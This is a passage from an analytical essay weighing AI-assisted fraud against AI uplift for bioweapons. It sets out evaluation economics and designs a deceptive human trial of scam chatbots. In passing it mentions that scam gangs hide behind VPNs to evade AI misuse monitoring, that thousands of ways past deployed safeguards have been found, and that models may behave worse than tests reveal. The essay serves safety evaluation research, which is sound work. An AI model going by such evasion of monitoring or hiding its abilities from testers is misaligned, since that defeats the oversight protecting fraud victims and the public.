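An average also doesn't show when the harm occurs. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, includes a hypothetical graph of a disease that kills steadily and a pandemic that kills in a single spike, with similar yearly averages. The break-even calculation likewise treats $5 billion stolen every year for 2,000 years as equal to $10 trillion lost at once. For anyone who considers the sudden loss worse, the break-even is lower than 1 in 2,000.

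### Can speculation outrank observed harm?

A critic can object that this method lets anyone win an argument by imagining a large enough disaster. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes studies of AI and biological risk as often speculative. The method can rank the savings that people actually lost last year below a figure produced by multiplying several guesses.

Supporters of fraud testing could use the same method. They could suppose that automated scams have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of destroying trust in online payments and costing the world $1 quadrillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, twice the illustrative $5 billion. Records of past fraud could not refute this estimate, and anyone who accepts every such estimate can justify any budget.

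Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance". If a tester thinks AI is equally likely to add 0.001 or 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, the average is about 0.1 points, twice the break-even level. Even a tester who is fairly confident that the danger is negligible could have good reason to worry about being wrong.

The objection is much stronger against some estimates than others. A break-even probability of 1 in 2,000 is small but not absurdly so, and forecasters can at least compare it with laboratory results and known attempts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimate the yearly risk of human extinction from bioterrorism, at about 1.4 in a million, by extending their pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. No evidence about real attacks comes anywhere near that scale. A tester could reasonably calculate the expected loss with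 and without such extremes, and put less trust in any ranking that depends on them.

The same caution applies to the institute's 2026 survey. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it advances rapidly, and a 0.08% chance if it advances slowly. At $8.75 million per death, losing a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, would cost $7 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. Including this forecast would make every other number in the comparison negligible. The forecast also covers all the ways AI might cause such a catastrophe, not just helping with weapons.

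### What the dollar figures leave out

If a gang steals $1,000 from a pensioner, the world's total wealth may not fall, because the gang now has the money. But nobody gains the output lost in a pandemic. On a narrow economic view, counting stolen money at full value therefore exaggerates the harm of fraud compared with a catastrophe.

But few people would treat the gang's gain as making up for the pensioner's loss, and fraud also uses up real resources. Bank investigators, security engineers and the scammers themselves could have spent their time on something else. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a review of 27 estimates, separates the money stolen from the costs of responding to crimes and preventing them. It leaves out harms that are harder to measure.

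Those harms may be the worst part of fraud. Some victims kill themselves. Others lose the savings they needed for care in old age, or stop trusting their own judgement. Gangs hold trafficked workers captive and force them to run scams. People who have learned to distrust strangers may ignore a real call from their bank, and honest businesses then have to spend more to prove who they are. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents to a World Economic Forum survey said fraud had affected them or someone they knew in 2025. This suggests the harm is widespread but doesn't show how severe it is.

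Nobody has a reliable total for these harms. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, about 570 extra deaths a year would add as much harm as the $5 billion in stolen money. If the full harm were ten times the money stolen, AI's contribution would be $50 billion a year, and the break-even would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200.

The catastrophe figures are also incomplete, because the Lloyd's estimates measure lost output but not the value of lives lost. The average epidemic in Righetti's model would kill 2.5 million people, which at the same value per life comes to about $22 trillion. A fair comparison with fraud has to count deaths from both or from neither.

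### Can many small harms outweigh mass death?

Converting everything to dollars assumes that enough small losses can outweigh any number of deaths. At $8.75 million per life, 2.5 million deaths would equal 31 billion thefts of $700, or nearly four for every person alive. If the deaths have a 1 in 2,000 chance, about 16 million such thefts would equal the expected loss. Some philosophers accept this assumption, while others reject it.

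In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) defends the view that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Most people would rather one person died than that five million people each took a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would probably die. Most would also rather five million people took that risk than that they all had a headache for a day. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million headaches. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) finds a similar conflict between refusing to let headaches outweigh a life and accepting a tiny risk of death to cure a headache. People make a similar trade when they drive to a shop to save a few dollars.

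Limited aggregation is a popular middle position, on which a harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the worst harm on the other side. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues that saving many people from being permanently bedridden can matter more than saving one from death, but that preventing a very minor harm can't, however many people would suffer it. This view probably matches the way many people think, though its difficulties have long been debated and Kowalczyk (2024) adds another in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*.

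Fraud can still count under limited aggregation because its harms vary in severity. Losing $70 on patio furniture that doesn't exist looks comparable to a headache, but losing a pension may be closer to a disabling injury, and some frauds end in a victim's suicide. Even without the small thefts, most of the money lost would still count if losing life savings is serious enough to be weighed against deaths at all. Of the $893 million in losses from complaints that mentioned AI, $632 million came from investment scams, where the average loss was $145,100.

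The low probability of a catastrophe creates a separate problem. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk to the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths on average, but the usual versions of limited aggregation favour saving the Texans. On one of them, each New Yorker's risk is too small to count against a certain death.

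Francis thinks this is a mistake. He changes the case so that a lottery will definitely kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and we can either prevent those deaths or save one named Californian. Each New Yorker still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so by the same reasoning we should save the Californian and let 800 people die. He concludes that a small risk of death should count against a certain death, and that we should sometimes save the larger number.

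His conclusion supports taking weapons misuse seriously, but the choice between fraud and weapons is less stark than the one in his example, because testers don't know who next year's fraud victims will be either. In 2025, about one American in 15,000 filed a complaint that mentioned AI. If AI added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide, the average person's risk of dying in it would rise by about 1 in 6.6 million. In both cases the potential victims are unknown people facing small risks, so a preference for helping identifiable victims doesn't favour testing for one over the other.

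### What holds up when the inputs change

The table shows the expected yearly loss from AI's help with biological weapons, depending on how much that help raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe and how much the catastrophe would cost.

| Increase in yearly chance | $1 trillion catastrophe | $10 trillion | $41.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 percentage points | $50 million | $500 million | $2.1 billion |
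| 0.05 points | $500 million | $5 billion | $21 billion |
| 0.4 points | $4 billion | $40 billion | $167 billion |
| 1.2 points | $12 billion | $120 billion | $500 billion |

The top row shows the risk AI would add if it doubled the risk estimated by a forecaster at the lower quartile of the 77. The 0.4 points come from the imagined trial with a fivefold benefit, and the 1.2 points from the experts' 2025 forecast about the virology test.

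In the top row, $5 billion of added fraud is worse than the weapons risk whatever the catastrophe costs. In the bottom row, the weapons risk is worse at every cost, and with a $10 trillion catastrophe it is still worse even if the full harm of fraud is ten times the money stolen. In the middle rows, either risk can be worse. Being sure that one danger is greater therefore requires a strong claim about how much AI raises the chance of an attack.

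That increase is also the least certain input. The increases in the table differ by a factor of 240 and the costs by a factor of about 42, while the fraud figures, which range from $893 million to $20 billion, differ by a factor of about 22. Better fraud statistics wouldn't settle this comparison while the estimates of weapons risk remain so far apart.

Waiting to see whether attacks happen won't settle the question either. Ruling out a 1.2-percentage-point increase from AI in the annual chance of an attack, at the usual 95% standard, would take about 250 years without an attack, and ruling out the break-even increase of 0.05 points would take about 6,000.

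## When another test is worth running

Since a test is only useful if somebody acts on it, its worth depends on how likely the result is to change a decision, and how much harm the change would prevent:

worth of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × harm that the change prevents − cost of the test

Suppose a fraud test has a 20% chance of prompting a new safeguard that would prevent 1% of the $5 billion that AI might add to fraud losses in a year. The safeguard would save $50 million, so the test is worth up to $10 million, less its cost. Suppose also that a weapons test has a 5% chance of prompting a safeguard that would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million in losses a year, twice as much as the fraud safeguard. But the weapons test is worth only up to $5 million, less its cost, because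 it is a quarter as likely to prompt a safeguard.

None of these inputs is a measurement, and changing just one of them can reverse the order:

| What changes | Fraud test | Weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $5 million |
| AI adds only $893 million to fraud losses | $1.8 million | $5 million |
| The fraud safeguard prevents 0.4% of losses | $4 million | $5 million |
| The weapons test has a 15% chance of changing a decision | $10 million | $15 million |
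| The weapons safeguard cuts the yearly chance by 3 in 100,000 | $10 million | $15 million |
| The catastrophe costs $41.7 trillion | $10 million | $21 million |

The harm prevented also has to be a net figure. If the company would have added the safeguard six months later anyway, the test adds only six months of protection. A misleading result can also cause harm. If the fraud test has a 5% chance of wrongly leading the company to drop a protection that prevents 2% of the losses, it causes $5 million of expected harm, which halves its value.

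According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make very consequential decisions about releasing models. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities may override even accurate results.

A result can also change beliefs without changing what anyone does. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lowered the median forecast of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, which reduced the estimated expected losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe by $10 billion. But the trial made people safer only if it led a company or government to do something useful that it would not otherwise have done, such as moving money to a more urgent test.

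The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of its researchers helped run the trial. In the example above, a repeat at that price would pay for itself only if it had at least a 1.9% chance of prompting the weapons safeguard.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat in 2026 would find. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and half the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. A result in that range would surprise almost nobody and probably change nothing. But the same panel misjudged the first trial, and newer models may give better advice. If half the novices with AI succeeded, the median forecaster would put the chance of an epidemic at 1.3%. The main reason to run a repeat is therefore that the result might be far from the forecast.

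A reassuring result is less useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests can't rule out a harmful ability, and that a model could behave worse than anything testers find. A company would be unwise to remove a weapons safeguard because of one reassuring result. Tests of the safeguards themselves give a company more to act on. Participants in one competition cited in the same document found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

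### Watching fraud after release

A developer can release a model and watch for scams instead of testing it for fraud beforehand, but doing the same with weapons would be too risky. Watching can also reveal threats that no test would. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

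METR proposes something similar even for biology. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. So METR suggests running large human trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the releases in between. If a trial finds a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards. METR accepts that this approach fails if the company can't withdraw the model, or if the risk between trials is too high to accept. By that reasoning, the schedule suits fraud better than biology, because a few months of extra scams are bad but not catastrophic.

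However, someone has to notice the extra scams. Police and bank records don't show which losses AI caused, and the totals vary a lot anyway. If a new model had added 5%, or about £29 million, to British losses from authorised payment fraud in 2025, nobody could have distinguished the increase from the usual variation.

The developer can look at its users' accounts, but the gangs it catches may be the careless ones. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 compound insiders about AI, and 30 said that workers had to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides the user's location. The friendly stages of a romance scam also look innocent. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no outside body checked whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

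Only outsiders can look for misuse of open-weight models, by interviewing criminals or studying leaked chat logs, and the release can't be undone if they find it. This is a good reason to test an open-weight model for fraud before publishing it, even if testing a private model with the same abilities could wait.

Criminals can also switch models. Suppose a gang takes $100,000 a month without AI, $130,000 with the best model and $125,000 with the second best. If the maker of the best model shuts the gang out, victims save $5,000 a month, not $30,000. This weakens the case for monitoring, and for testing before release just as much if the only likely response is for one company to restrict its own model. The case is stronger for tests whose results banks and phone companies can use, because their defences work whichever model the gang chooses.

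### The missing fraud trial

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of how much language models help with harmful tasks. Eight concern chemical, biological or similar weapons, one concerns hacking, and none concerns fraud. Mai and colleagues, who tested the advice that models give fraudsters, want future studies to include comparisons with people and to go beyond text. The closest to a full trial is the small, week-long friendship experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

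A better trial would randomly assign each participant to one new online friend for at least four weeks. The friend would be a trained person, a chatbot, or a trained person using a chatbot, which are the three conditions Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The third condition represents today's scam compounds. The human friends should be people who persuade for a living, such as salespeople, with weeks of practice and a bonus for success. The trial would need dozens of them so that one unusually charming person couldn't distort the result. Participants could stop replying at any time, as real targets can.

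Other participants would speak to their new friend by phone, under the same three conditions. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) also offers a way to test defences. Its researchers simulated a scam call about the arrest of a fraud ring. One group of participants received no warnings, while two others received different kinds of AI-generated alerts. The researchers then asked about reactions such as wanting to end the call. They had told participants beforehand that the call might be a scam, so a longer trial could show whether such alerts work on people who have begun to trust the caller.

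Near the end, the friend would recommend a fake investment platform, where participants could put in money that the researchers had given them to keep. The main result would be the cost per compliant target, which is the scammer's total spending divided by the number of people who send money. Suppose a worker paid $2.25 an hour spends ten hours on each target, and 10% of targets pay. Each success costs $225 in wages. If a chatbot costs $1 per target and persuades only 6%, each success costs about $17. The chatbot would be far more useful to a gang, even though it persuades a smaller share of targets.

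*I Do Intend to Deliver* reports a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment for its free-furniture scam, but AI models played the buyers. A human trial could show whether cheap simulations like this one predict how people behave. If they do, testers could use them for most new models and save human trials for surprising results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar method for uplift in general, using past trials to learn how to predict uplift from benchmark scores.

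Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If 10% of people pay the human friend, detecting their example of a fivefold increase would take about 30 people per group, but smaller increases would also matter for mass fraud. Detecting a doubling would take about 325 per group, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 1,130.

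The researchers should also run a pilot to estimate what share of people pay. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their biology trial that 18.8% of novices without AI would complete the core tasks. That was nearly three times the actual share, so the trial was too small. If the fraud trial finds no clear difference between the chatbot and the human, that won't prove they are equally effective. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a test of equivalence, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. If 10% of people pay, showing that the two payment rates are within five percentage points of each other would take about 940 people per group.

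### Ethical limits

The ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to deceive their volunteers if the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, telling volunteers in advance would defeat the purpose of the study, and no design without deception was feasible. The researchers also had to reveal the truth immediately afterwards and let volunteers delete their data.

A month-long trial involving money would make the first condition harder to meet. After only one week, a volunteer told the researchers, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The friendships should therefore stay platonic, and participants shouldn't be able to lose their own money. The researchers should stop a conversation at the first sign of serious distress, and shouldn't clone the voice of a participant's relative without that relative's consent. They would probably have to exclude people who are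 bereaved or very lonely, so the trial might underestimate the danger.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest building phishing experiments into training that companies already run. A bank could do the same with longer scams by offering customers a month of scam training and warning them that somebody will try to fool them, without saying who or when. These customers would be more suspicious than usual, but they would have agreed to the deception and might learn to recognise real scams.

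### Cost and risk compared with a biology trial

The biology trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It estimates that two well-known sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a trial with people isn't necessarily more expensive.

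A fraud trial might cost about the same in total but far less per person. The following estimate assumes six groups of 325 people, with half the groups texting and half talking by phone:

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,950 people at $300 each | $585,000 |
| Human friends | 1,300 conversations, 10 hours each at $30 an hour | $390,000 |
| Research staff | Four people for a year at $150,000 | $600,000 |
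| Software, monitoring and counselling | | $100,000 |
| Total | | $1,675,000 |

At that price, the trial would pay for itself if it had just over a 3% chance of prompting the $50 million fraud safeguard. Testing one more chatbot by text would require another 325 people and cost about $100,000.

The biology trial and a fraud trial carry different risks. In the biology trial, participants handled living cells in a lab, but they had safety training, worked with a harmless virus and knew what they were taking part in. The main danger to others was that the published results might help an attacker, so an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts had to approve publication. A fraud trial would put nobody in physical danger, but it would deceive its participants and produce a chatbot that the researchers had tested and improved for scamming. Gressel and colleagues kept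 their chatbot's code private and let only verified researchers request it. A larger trial would need at least the same protection.

Both kinds of trial also go out of date quickly. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with experience of such studies described the problems they had met and some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that keep track of versions. With a standard set of scam scripts, researchers could repeat a fraud trial on a new model without wondering whether a change in the results came from the model or the script.

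### Who could act on the results

Vaccaro and colleagues set out tasks for developers, researchers, funders and regulators. For fraud, the list should also include banks, phone companies, and the dating sites and social networks where scams begin. Different findings would be useful to different organisations:

| Possible finding | Who could act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot alone does as well as a person using one | Developers | Look for accounts that run many friendships at once, and reconsider publishing the weights |
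| Most people pay within a day of hearing about the investment | Banks | Delay large first payments to a new recipient |
| A warning during the call makes people hang up | Phone companies | Offer the warning to customers |
| Targets who move to a private messaging app are more likely to pay | Dating sites and social networks | Warn users when a new contact suggests moving |
| Several companies' models greatly reduce the cost per victim | Regulators | Require fraud tests before release, or make platforms verify advertisers |

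Banks may be able to help stop fraud even if AI makes scam conversations much cheaper. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates a scam campaign with 50 money-mule accounts and 1,000 new contacts a day, some of them AI decoys that waste the scammer's time. Making the scammer up to eight times as productive, or making conversations cheaper, changed the pace of the campaign, but the supply of mule accounts remained the basic limit. The researchers fixed the number of accounts in advance, so real gangs may not face the same limit. Still, the result suggests that a fraud trial should record where people are told to send money, because a bank could use that information to find the accounts.

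Fewer organisations could act on the results of a weapons trial. Developers could strengthen their safeguards, sellers of synthetic DNA could check orders more carefully, and governments could require both. METR warns that new safeguards can take months to build, so developers should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. Otherwise, a developer that gets an alarming result would have to either delay the model or release it without enough protection.

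AI developers have little financial reason to fund a fraud trial, because if a bank uses the results to stop scams, the savings go to the bank and its customers. British banks have a better reason, because they must refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. Preventing 1% of their 2025 losses would save about £5.8 million a year. A trial with a 20% chance of leading to that improvement would be worth about £1.2 million in its first year, which would cover most of its estimated cost.
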